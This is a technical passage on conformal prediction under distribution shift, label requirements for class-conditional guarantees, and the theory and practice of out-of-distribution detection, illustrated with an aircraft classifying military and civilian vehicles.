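**Reweighting for covariate shift.** Tibshirani and colleagues restored the guarantee under covariate shift by weighting each calibration score with the likelihood ratio, which is an input's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the original data. Engineers use the same ratio to estimate accuracy under this kind of shift.

The researchers tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. They created a covariate shift by choosing test examples with known unequal probabilities. Over 5,000 trials, ordinary split conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting with the true likelihood ratio raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

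Engineers have to estimate the ratio. They can train a second classifier to tell field inputs from home inputs, then divide its probability for "field" by its probability for "home". In the wing experiment, ratios estimated this way gave 91.0% coverage. But the inputs had only five dimensions, and one of the two classifiers had the same form as the shift. Estimating the ratio is much harder for images, which have thousands of dimensions.

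Weighting reduces the effective number of calibration examples, even when the ratio is perfect. A common formula for the effective number is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each example's weight. In the earlier fog example, 10 of the 1,000 home images have a weight of 50 each, and the clear ones have a weight of about 0.5 each. By this formula, the 1,000 images are equivalent to about 40 equally weighted ones.

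A high coverage target makes the shortage worse, because the method also gives the new image its own weight and treats its unknown score as infinite. A new foggy image has a weight of 50 out of a total of 1,050, or 4.8%. A 99% target allows only 1% of the weight to lie above the threshold, so the threshold for foggy images is infinite and every foggy image's set contains both labels. These sets satisfy the guarantee but provide no information about the vehicles in the images.

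Weights can also correct for label shift. Either correction requires knowing which kind of shift has occurred, and unlabelled images alone are generally not enough to determine that.

**Adjusting after each answer.** Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, works under any shift if the system learns the true answer after each prediction. The method makes the next prediction sets larger when recent ones have missed the true answer too often, and smaller when they have missed it too rarely. For a 90% target, it might raise the permitted error rate by 0.1 percentage points after each success and lower it by 0.9 points after each miss, so that the changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

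As Barber and Tibshirani (2025) explain in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, the method guarantees coverage only on average over the whole stream of predictions. An aircraft that makes 900 correct predictions in clear weather and 100 wrong ones in fog still achieves 90% coverage. The method's adjustments make a long run of misses less likely, but they start only after the first misses. They also depend on learning the true outcomes. An electricity company soon learns how much power it transferred, but an aircraft may never learn what it fired at.

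**Planning for the worst case.** Robust versions of conformal prediction guarantee coverage for every field distribution within a stated distance of the home distribution. A simple version follows from Correia and Louizos's result about total variation distance. If that distance is at most 0.05, engineers who want 90% coverage in the field can aim for 95% at home. With 99 calibration vehicles, they use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

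The sets become larger even if no shift occurs, and some coverage targets can be met only by including every label. To guarantee 99% in the field at the same distance, for example, the engineers would have to aim for 104% on the calibration distribution, which is impossible. They also need a reason to believe that the distance is no more than 0.05. If an opponent starts hiding the tracks of military vehicles under nets, an estimate based on earlier deployments may be much too small.

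### How many field labels a useful guarantee needs

Engineers who can get field labels do not need these assumptions. If they label 99 randomly chosen field vehicles and use them as the calibration set, coverage in the field is 90% by the same argument, however different the field is from home. This is again an average over all vehicles, and a guarantee for each class needs more labels.

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (July 2026), Han, Qu and colleagues tested how well thresholds calibrated on the original distribution maintain coverage for each class after a shift. They compared one shared threshold with a separate threshold for each class, both with a 90% coverage target. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the shared threshold first, then for the separate ones.

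| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 88.1%, 88.1% | 69.9%, 77.2% | 3.9, 4.7 |
| Human actions, different collection and sensor | 5 | 50.1%, 49.4% | 0.0%, 0.1% | 0.7, 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 100 | 83.8%, 82.4% | 38.7%, 66.9% | 2.6, 3.6 |
| Everyday objects, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1%, 97.4% | 19.2%, 86.4% | 1.6, 3.3 |
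| Varied objects, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2%, 94.5% | 45.6%, 61.7% | 4.9, 13.9 |

When the classifier moved from clip art to photographs, average coverage was 98.1%, well above the target, but the prediction sets omitted the correct label for four out of five examples of the worst class. Separate thresholds largely fixed this, but they did almost nothing for human actions recorded with a different sensor. On sketches and photographs, they helped the worst class but nearly tripled the size of the sets, and average coverage among the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. Han and colleagues point out that the thresholds set on the original data are not enough to predict which of these results will occur.

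Unlabelled field images, however many, cannot solve the problem in general. Han and colleagues proved that, if the shift is unrestricted, two fields can have identical inputs but need different thresholds for a class. This extends the identical-inputs argument to prediction sets. A system can always be safe by returning every label, so they measured how large the sets must be to remain safe.

Suppose that 34 of every 100 field vehicles have visible tracks and 24 of those are military. The other 66 may all be civilian, or 26 of them may be military vehicles with hidden tracks. In the first case, the sets need to include "military" only for vehicles with visible tracks. In the second, covering 90% of the 50 military vehicles means including "military" for at least 21 of the 26 with hidden tracks. The system cannot tell those 26 from the other 40, so it has to include "military" for about four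 in five of the 66. If all 66 are civilian, about 53 of their sets include "military" unnecessarily. The result does not apply to covariate shift, label shift or other cases in which home and field data are related in a known way.

Han and colleagues also calculated how many field labels are enough. For each class, they score labelled field examples and set a threshold high enough to cover the class with the required confidence. The highest finite threshold they can set is the largest score in the sample. With a 90% coverage target, this threshold is too low only if all m examples score in the lowest 90% of the class, which has a probability of 0.9ᵐ.

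For 10 classes and 95% assurance that every threshold is high enough, the method allows each class a failure probability of 0.05 / (2 × 10), or 0.25%. (This is half of an equal share of the 5%.) The smallest m for which 0.9ᵐ is no more than 0.0025 is 57. At 99% coverage, the condition is 0.99ᵐ ≤ 0.0025, and the smallest m is 597. The general formula, with K classes and a permitted failure probability δ, is

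m ≥ ln(δ / 2K) / ln(1 − α)

The method therefore needs at least 570 field labels in total for 90% coverage and 5,970 for 99%. The second figure is much larger than the 300 faultless tests described earlier, mostly because there are 10 classes. With only one class and the whole 5% allowance, 99% coverage would require 299 labels.

These totals assume that engineers can ask for examples of a particular class. If they instead label vehicles as they appear, and a class makes up one vehicle in 20, they need about 1,140 labels on average to collect 57 examples of it, and about 11,940 to collect 597. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues used an average of 91 labels per class, the minimum for that many classes. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, an average of 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

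The minimum number of labels also gives a cautious threshold, because the threshold is then the largest score in the sample. To get close to the smallest threshold that works, the number of labels per class must grow with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels. Han and colleagues proved that no method that fixes each class's label count in advance can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

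In their experiment with 60 human actions, 79 labels per class was just above the minimum of 74, and the guaranteed sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary field thresholds, which carry no such guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.3 times as large. With only 19 labels per class, ordinary field thresholds gave 75.7% coverage for the weakest tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% for home thresholds, which use no field labels. The field thresholds overtook the home thresholds at about 42 labels per class.

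### Using field labels to learn where a classifier fails

A field sample too small to retrain a classifier may still be enough to learn where the classifier goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues proposed using such a sample in a method they call audited conformal prediction. They leave the classifier unchanged and split the labelled field examples into two parts. One part trains an audit model to predict whether the classifier's answer is right. The audit model can use the image, the classifier's confidence, or the image's distance from the training data. The other part is the calibration set.

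Suppose the classifier labels a truck in fog "military" with 97% confidence, but the audit model estimates that such answers are right only 60% of the time. With two classes, the method replaces the probabilities of 97% and 3% with 60% and 40%, then applies split conformal prediction as usual. The prediction set for this truck is now more likely to contain both labels. The method guarantees average coverage in the field even if the audit model is poor, because the calibration examples come from the field. A good audit model makes the sets larger where the classifier is unreliable and smaller elsewhere. In the experiments, this substantially improved coverage on the harder inputs, although the method does not guarantee that improvement.

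Another version guarantees coverage separately for inputs that the audit model considers reliable and unreliable. If the audit model puts some inputs in the wrong group, the guarantee is weaker for the truly unreliable ones. With a 90% target, their coverage can fall short by up to 1.1 times the share of all inputs in the wrong group, divided by the share that are truly unreliable. If 20% of inputs are truly unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs in the wrong group, coverage for the unreliable ones could be as low as 79%.

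Zhou and colleagues give fraud detection as an example use for this, because fraudsters keep changing their methods. Each change can also make the labelled sample out of date. Both versions of the guarantee require later inputs to be exchangeable with that sample, so new field labels are needed when an aircraft moves to another valley or an opponent changes the camouflage.

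## When is it possible in theory to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs?

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can run in flight without field labels, but engineers have to build it mostly from familiar data. Theorists have asked whether an algorithm can learn this task from familiar data alone. This is impossible without any assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, but it becomes possible if, for example, the algorithm can assume that a gap of known size separates them from the familiar ones.

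### The learning problem

The usual mathematical version of the problem comes from Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper. A learner receives labelled examples from a familiar distribution. In use, a share π of the inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution instead. The learner has no examples of these inputs and does not know π. It must produce a detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs and assigns familiar ones to the right class. With only one familiar class, the detector just accepts or rejects, and its error is

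error = (1 − π) × (share of familiar inputs it rejects) + π × (share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts)

A case pairs one familiar distribution with one unfamiliar distribution. Assumptions about the world determine which cases are possible. Detection is learnable for a set of cases if, as the number of training examples grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error of any detector in the class it chooses from. That lowest error need not be zero. The algorithm must approach it at a guaranteed rate that holds for every case in the set and every value of π.

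Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs for all distributions, so every positive result must restrict the cases it covers. Ordinary classification, by contrast, has algorithms that can learn it for all distributions.

### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

Suppose each input is a single number. Familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar ones are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. A detector should accept everything below 0.5 and reject everything above 1. Half of the familiar inputs and half of the unfamiliar ones fall between 0.5 and 1, where a detector cannot tell them apart from the number alone.

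If the two kinds are equally common, half of all inputs fall in this overlap, and any rule misclassifies half of those, so no detector can have an error rate below 25%. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives the general formula (1 + TV)/2 for the highest possible rate of correct detection when the two kinds are equally common. TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0.5 here, so the best rate is 75%. The paper applies the formula to a model's confidence, where TV measures how much the distribution of confidence on familiar inputs differs from that on unfamiliar ones.

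A learner only has to approach the best achievable error, so the 25% minimum does not by itself make detection unlearnable. But the best rule depends on π. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting the whole overlap gives an error of 5% and rejecting it gives 45%. If 90% are unfamiliar, these figures are reversed. The training data are the same in both situations, so the learner has no basis for choosing between the two rules. Rejecting a random half of the overlap gives an error of 25% at every mixture, which is 20 points above the best achievable error in both situations.

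Fang and colleagues turn this into a test. Accepting everything causes no errors on familiar inputs, and rejecting everything causes none on unfamiliar ones. A detector that was nearly optimal at every mixture would have to do almost as well as both, so its error would be close to zero even at equal shares, where the minimum is 25%. In general, detection with an unknown mixture is learnable only if, for every π,

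best error = (1 − π) × (best error on familiar inputs) + π × (best error on unfamiliar inputs)

In the example, the left side is 25% when the shares are equal, and the right side is zero. If every case is possible, including those with overlap, the test fails for any class with at least two detectors that accept different inputs.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a learner who knows the mixture in advance can sometimes succeed despite an overlap. In the example, a learner who knew that 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, and where they lay, would accept the overlap and achieve the lowest possible error, 5%.

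Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs also affects how the detector should work with the classifier. In another example from Garov and Chaudhuri, retold here with vehicles, every image has a 40% chance of showing an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, a 30% chance of showing a military one and a 30% chance of showing a civilian one. A separate detector accepts every image, because each is 60% likely to be familiar. The classifier then chooses "military" or "civilian" and is wrong 70% of the time. A single system that compared all three answers would choose "unfamiliar" and be wrong 60% of the time. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, a good detector and a good classifier can be learned separately and combined without this extra error.

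Many researchers score detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. AUC does not depend on π, but Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable by this measure if every case is possible. Suppose a detector uses only colour, and half of the familiar vehicles are green and half grey. A new kind of vehicle might be always green or always grey. If it is green, ranking grey above green as more familiar gives an AUC of 75%. If it is grey, the same ranking gives 25%. The familiar vehicles are the same in both cases, so they provide no reason to prefer either ranking.

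### Why the absence of overlap is not enough

No photograph of a tank is also a photograph of a combine harvester, so it seems natural to assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even then. Their theorem applies when the class of detectors meets three conditions:

- For every input, some detector in the class rejects it.
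- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector in the class can accept.
- The class has a finite VC dimension.

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of detectors is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For example, the class of detectors that each accept one unbroken range of numbers has a VC dimension of 2. These detectors can divide two numbers in all four ways, but they can't accept the outer two of three numbers while rejecting the middle one. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is enough to make a class learnable.

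Now suppose that half of the familiar inputs are 1, the other half are 3, and all the unfamiliar ones are 2. The familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, but every detector in the class makes mistakes. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best detector accepts everything from 1 to 3 and has an error of 10%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best detector accepts only 1, or only 3, and has an error of 5%. Once again, the best choice depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, which the learner does not know.

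Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues show that common designs also meet the first condition, including detectors that accept an input when its softmax confidence passes a threshold.

### Learning by memory

The theorem does not apply if the number of possible inputs is finite and the class contains enough detectors. Suppose a sensor has 100 possible readings, and no reading is both familiar and unfamiliar. A learner can accept the readings that appeared in training and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects a familiar one only if it did not appear in training. After 10,000 examples, it rejects less than 0.4% of familiar inputs on average, whatever their distribution.

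Fang and colleagues consider the case where there is one familiar class, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the set of available detectors includes the one that accepts everything. They prove that detection is then learnable in every case without overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs only if the set contains almost every possible detector. For fully connected neural networks, they prove that some architecture makes detection learnable in all cases without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Larger networks of the same general shape then also work.

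Digital images technically meet this condition, but the theorem offers little reassurance about them in practice. There are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels for each colour. A network that could separate them in every possible way would be far too large to build, and the learner could not rely on seeing the same image twice.

A different positive result limits the number of familiar distributions instead. Suppose an aircraft will work in one of three valleys and engineers know the distribution of traffic in each. Detection is learnable if and only if the class of detectors meets what Fang and colleagues call the compatibility condition. For each valley and any small tolerance, the class must contain a single detector that is at most that much worse than any other, both on the familiar inputs and on the unfamiliar ones, whichever unfamiliar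 distribution occurs there.

With only three candidates, the learner can soon tell from the training data which valley it is and look up a suitable detector. The extra error then shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of examples. Fang and colleagues argue that this setting is realistic because developers only have a finite number of datasets. But to check the compatibility condition, engineers need to know which unfamiliar inputs can occur in each valley.

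### Learning without a fixed amount of data

Fang and colleagues require one guaranteed rate of learning for all cases, so the number of training examples needed depends only on the desired error and confidence. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability. They also study a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability, in which the learner may keep collecting examples until it meets a stopping rule. It must eventually stop and produce a good detector with high probability, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need.

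They prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to meet even this weaker requirement. Suppose familiar readings are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a learner stops after 1,000 of them. In a second case, familiar readings avoid a stretch one millionth wide, and every unfamiliar input has the same reading, somewhere inside that stretch, so the two kinds do not overlap. In at least 99.9% of samples from the first case, no reading falls in the stretch, so the sample could equally have come from the second. If the learner collects more data before it stops, a narrower stretch causes the same problem.

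The stretch could be anywhere between 0 and 1. To be safe in every version of the second case, the learner must reject most readings it has not seen, but in the first case almost all of those readings are familiar. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that any learner has an expected error of at least π(1 − π) in some case. When half the inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 25%. When 10% are unfamiliar, it is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

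Unlike the earlier theorem, this one lets the learner choose any detector. It also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that the compatibility condition might be enough whenever the class of detectors is learnable in ordinary classification. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, each detector accepts every reading in a range except one. This class has a VC dimension of 1 because, given two readings, a detector can reject either one but not both.

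### Gaps and smooth densities

Detection is possible if every unfamiliar input is farther than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The learner accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data cover more of the familiar region. Its guarantee about unfamiliar inputs is a certificate that assumes this separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

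A gap alone gives only non-uniform learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri explain this with a version of the "no free lunch" theorem from ordinary learning theory. Suppose a learner may use 100 examples, and there are 300 widely separated points. A random 200 of them are familiar and equally common, and the other 100 are unfamiliar. After training, the learner still hasn't seen at least 100 of the familiar points or any of the unfamiliar ones, and it has no way to tell the two groups apart. A learner that accepts the unseen points is wrong on every unfamiliar input, and one that rejects them is wrong on at least half of the familiar inputs. For some choice of the 200 familiar points, the expected error is therefore at least the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2. Allowing more examples doesn't help, because the same argument applies whenever there are three times as many points as examples.

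If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, only a limited number of separated points fit into it, and detection becomes uniformly learnable. But it can require an enormous number of examples. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof divides the region into small cubes and requires enough examples to hit every cube that contains a noticeable share of the familiar inputs. If the region is ten times as wide as the gap, their formula gives about 15,000 examples for an error below 1% with 99% confidence when each input is one number, about 900,000 when it is two numbers, and about 5 × 10²¹ when it is ten. Fewer may be enough, because these amounts are sufficient but not necessary, and real data often occupy a small part of the available space. But a photograph has thousands of dimensions, so the formula's figure for raw images is too large to be useful.

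The gap may be unnecessary if there is a known limit on how abruptly the density of inputs can change. If the density of familiar inputs must fall gradually to zero before any unfamiliar region begins, the learner can accept inputs only in regions where training examples are common. If the limit applies to the unfamiliar inputs instead, few of them can lie very close to a familiar one, so the learner can accept inputs within a small distance of its training examples. Both versions rule out the case above, in which all the unfamiliar inputs were concentrated on one reading.

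Fang and colleagues have a related result for bounded densities. They assume that the density of an equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs stays within a fixed factor of a reference density throughout a known region. If that factor is 2, a gap that makes up 0.1% of the region can hold at most 0.4% of the unfamiliar inputs. Under this assumption, detection is learnable if the class satisfies a condition like a finite VC dimension and contains a perfect detector for every possible case.

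Garov and Chaudhuri also consider convex familiar regions, where every point on a straight line between two familiar inputs is also familiar. A learner can then accept everything in the smallest convex shape around its examples. This works when inputs are single numbers but can fail in two dimensions. If nearly all the familiar inputs lie on the edge of a circle, the smallest convex shape around a finite number of them contains no other points on the edge. The problem disappears if the familiar inputs have a density, so that no share of them is concentrated on an edge.

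The table gives their results. All rows assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Learnable if the learner decides when to stop? | Learnable with a fixed number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size; otherwise no |
| A known limit on how abruptly one of the densities changes | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size; otherwise no |
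| The familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The familiar region is convex and its inputs have a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a known maximum size |

### When engineers know the shape of the boundary

Another approach, which theorists call learning from positive examples, assumes that the true boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs belongs to a known class of shapes. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) notes that detection with a single familiar class can be viewed this way.

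The basic method is to find every shape in the class that contains all the training examples, then accept only the inputs that lie in all of those shapes. Suppose vehicles are familiar if their length and engine temperature both fall within unknown limits. On a chart of length against temperature, the familiar region is a rectangle, and the method draws the smallest rectangle that contains the examples. This smallest rectangle lies inside the true one, so the detector never accepts an unfamiliar vehicle. It can reject familiar vehicles only near the four edges of the true rectangle. With about 2,400 examples, engineers can be 99% sure that it rejects less than 1% of familiar vehicles.

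A fixed number of examples is enough because any intersection of such rectangles is another rectangle or empty. If the familiar region instead lies on one side of an unknown straight line, no fixed number is enough, because intersections of such regions can be polygons with any number of sides. A theorem from the 1980s gives the general rule that a class of shapes is learnable from positive examples if and only if the intersections of its shapes have a finite VC dimension.

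That theorem allows the learner to output an intersection that is not in the original class. Ben-David and colleagues settled the harder question of when the learner can output a shape from the class. The class must have a finite VC dimension, and the learner must have a list of shapes to choose from. Every shape on the list contains all the training examples, but any input that the examples do not force the learner to accept lies in only a small share of the shapes. The length of the list may depend on how small that share must be, but not on the examples.

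A learner that picks a shape at random from the list will then probably reject any particular unfamiliar input. For some classes, no deterministic learner can succeed. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that a finite VC dimension alone is not enough even for non-uniform learning.

### What the theorems mean for a working detector

Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". *MOOD* (2026) notes that research on image classifiers has likewise so far found no detector that is best on every benchmark. But the theorems concern the worst case in a set of possible cases, and they do not rule out a detector that works well on a particular kind of unfamiliar input. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have helpful properties, such as gaps, and because nobody chooses the test inputs specifically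 to defeat the detector. The second reason does not apply when an opponent disguises military vehicles to defeat the detector.

A detector that reduces each input to one score can also miss unfamiliar inputs, according to a 2021 theorem restated in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). If many different inputs share the same score, some unfamiliar distribution produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar one, so the detector rejects inputs from both equally often. For example, a detector that checked only a photograph's average brightness would miss any new object that left the average unchanged. Using several scores makes such coincidences less likely but does not rule them out.

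Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a learner might do better with a batch of unlabelled field inputs, which it could use to estimate π. This approach also has limits. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that use such a batch to reset their thresholds. Suppose a detector's threshold rejects the 5% of familiar inputs with the highest scores. In the field, 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, and their scores are distributed like those of that top 5%. The old threshold would reject all the unfamiliar inputs. But the field scores would look the same if every input were familiar and the familiar scores had drifted upwards, in which case the old threshold would reject 14.5% of familiar inputs.

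A detector guaranteed to reject at most 5% of familiar inputs therefore has to raise its threshold. Because it has the same data in both situations, it raises the threshold even when the unfamiliar inputs are real, and then it catches at most 34% of them. The theorem applies to any method of resetting the threshold without labels.

Most of the positive results also depend on an assumption that familiar data cannot confirm. Suppose engineers use the gap method and choose τ = 1 in some measure of distance between images. If images of combine harvesters are 0.8 from the nearest image of a military vehicle, the detector accepts them. The training data would be the same if that distance were 5. Unlabelled field images do not settle the question either, because an accepted harvester looks like another familiar vehicle. Fang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs similar to familiar ones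 may sometimes overlap with them, and say it is an open question when detection is feasible in such cases.

The choice of distance also matters, because two kinds of object may be separated in pixel space but not in a network's feature space, as with the fur seals and sea lions that a vision transformer confused. Garov and Chaudhuri observe that suitably trained networks often separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but engineers can check this only for unfamiliar inputs they have collected.

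This check can be quite informative for a known kind of novelty. If 500 randomly chosen photographs of combine harvesters all lie farther than τ from every training example, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the detector would accept fewer than 0.6% of harvester photographs taken under the same conditions. This bound does not apply to kinds of machine they did not think to photograph.

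## How well do detectors of unfamiliar inputs work in practice?

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs reject noise and other obviously abnormal inputs almost perfectly, but they often accept new kinds of objects that resemble familiar ones. The theorems about learning to detect unfamiliar inputs describe the worst case, so only experiments can show how a particular detector handles the inputs an aircraft is likely to encounter. Most practical detectors use an already trained classifier to compute a score for each input, and they reject the input if its score is on the wrong side of a threshold.

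### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability. It works to the extent that a network is less confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. The energy score also uses the size of the class scores, which the softmax discards. It is based on the quantity

ln(Σ eˢ)

where s stands for each class score in turn. (The energy is this number with its sign reversed.) For class scores of 2 and 0 the result is 2.1, and for −8 and −10 it is −7.9, although the confidence is 88% in both cases. An energy threshold can therefore reject the second input, which a confidence threshold cannot tell apart from the first.

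Other detectors use the features in the network's last hidden layer. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the average of a class, compared with how much that class normally varies:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of features for the new image, μ is the class average, and Σ is a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The detector computes D² for every class and keeps the smallest value. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10 among military vehicles. If a new image is 3 units from the average on the first feature, that difference adds 9 to D². The same difference on the second feature adds 0.09. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the closest training image instead of to the class averages.

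A density model needs no classifier. It learns how probable each possible image is under the familiar distribution, and the detector rejects improbable images. However, several studies have found that such models assign some unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. One reason is that the most probable input can be unlike any typical one. If an input consists of 10,000 independent numbers from a standard bell curve, nearly all inputs lie about 100 units from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, so an input of all zeros, such as a flat grey image, has a higher density than practically any real one.

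The level of detail at which a model learns frequencies also matters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a collection of pictures covering 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learned the frequency of every breed would rate dogs as far more unusual than cats, which doesn't help an engineer who wants to detect aeroplanes.

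A more accurate density model can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the familiar readings assigns low probability to values far from 0 in either direction, and it ranks a random familiar reading as more probable than a random unfamiliar one 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, assigns lower probability to higher readings and ranks the pair correctly 92% of the time. It does better only because the unfamiliar readings happen to be high, which engineers would not know in advance.

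Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. They tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, as a detector. It did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on photographs of textures. Although it had never been trained on the textures, it could often reconstruct them from noisy copies.

### Two ways to grade a detector

AUROC is another name for AUC, the ranking measure used in the learnability theorems. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. To measure the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, researchers set a threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. "Positive" here means "accepted as familiar". Hodge and colleagues use the opposite convention, so they call the same mistake a false negative.

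Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different false-positive rates when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Suppose the first detector scores 90% of unfamiliar inputs below every familiar input and the other 10% above every familiar input. Its AUROC is 0.90 and its false-positive rate is 10%. Suppose the second scores every unfamiliar input above the lowest-scoring tenth of familiar inputs and below the rest. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but its false-positive rate is 100%, because the threshold falls within that lowest tenth, below every unfamiliar input.

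The second measure is more informative for an aircraft that must either fire or withhold fire. Diers and Pigorsch (2022) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* that a working system needs a yes-or-no decision, not just a score. Hodge and colleagues say that in safety-critical work, missing few unfamiliar inputs matters more than achieving a high AUROC. They add that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it.

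### Where detectors do well

Early results were encouraging. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which slightly alters each image and applies temperature scaling to the softmax before measuring the model's confidence. In the comparison highlighted in the paper's abstract, ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

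Results on larger collections of photographs are more mixed. *SeTAR* (2024) replaces some of a network's tables of weights with simpler approximations. With ImageNet as the familiar collection, one version had an average AUROC of about 0.91 on four unfamiliar collections. Its false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images it accepted as familiar, averaged 40% and ranged from about 26% on plants and animals to 56% on textures. An engineer who saw only the AUROC might expect fewer of these errors.

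Detectors can also do well on unfamiliar classes that resemble the familiar ones if engineers can name the unfamiliar classes in advance. Hodge and colleagues report that the vision-language model CLIP detected images of such classes with over 90% accuracy when researchers gave it the class names. An aircraft's designers could give CLIP the name "combine harvester" only if they had thought of that class beforehand.

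Inputs very unlike the familiar ones are easier to detect because their differences add up across many features. Suppose a network has 100 unrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1 among familiar images. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar image is then about 100, with a standard deviation of 14. A photograph of a beach might differ from the average image of a military vehicle by 3 units on 20 features. This adds 180 to its squared distance and puts it far outside the familiar range.

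A combine harvester might differ by 3 units on only one feature. This adds 9 to the detector's score, which is well within the normal variation, so the AUROC is only about 0.67. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.97, but here variation in the other 99 features obscures the difference.

### What the classifier had no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that all detectors based on an ordinary classifier measure the wrong thing. These detectors measure whether an image's features are unusual or whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to choose, but neither is the same as whether the image comes from a different distribution.

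They demonstrated this with a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which classified about 95% of new images from those classes correctly. They then tried to separate images of dogs from the familiar images using Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because the network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs.

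To measure how common this problem is in larger networks, the researchers tested two residual networks and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet, with three collections of unfamiliar images. For each pairing of network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, and tested it on images they had held back. No real detector would have examples from the unfamiliar collection to learn from. Even the oracle could not clearly separate familiar images from those in ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs of classes outside the 1,000 that the networks were trained on.

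The oracle's shortfall, 1 minus its AUROC, suggests that the features lack some of the necessary information, as they plainly did for the dogs. But Li and colleagues go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible error for any method that uses those features. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only draw flat boundaries. A method with curved boundaries, such as Mahalanobis distance, might separate some images that the oracle could not.

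In a second experiment, the researchers measured how much irrelevant features reduce detection performance. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. They then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points. For the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

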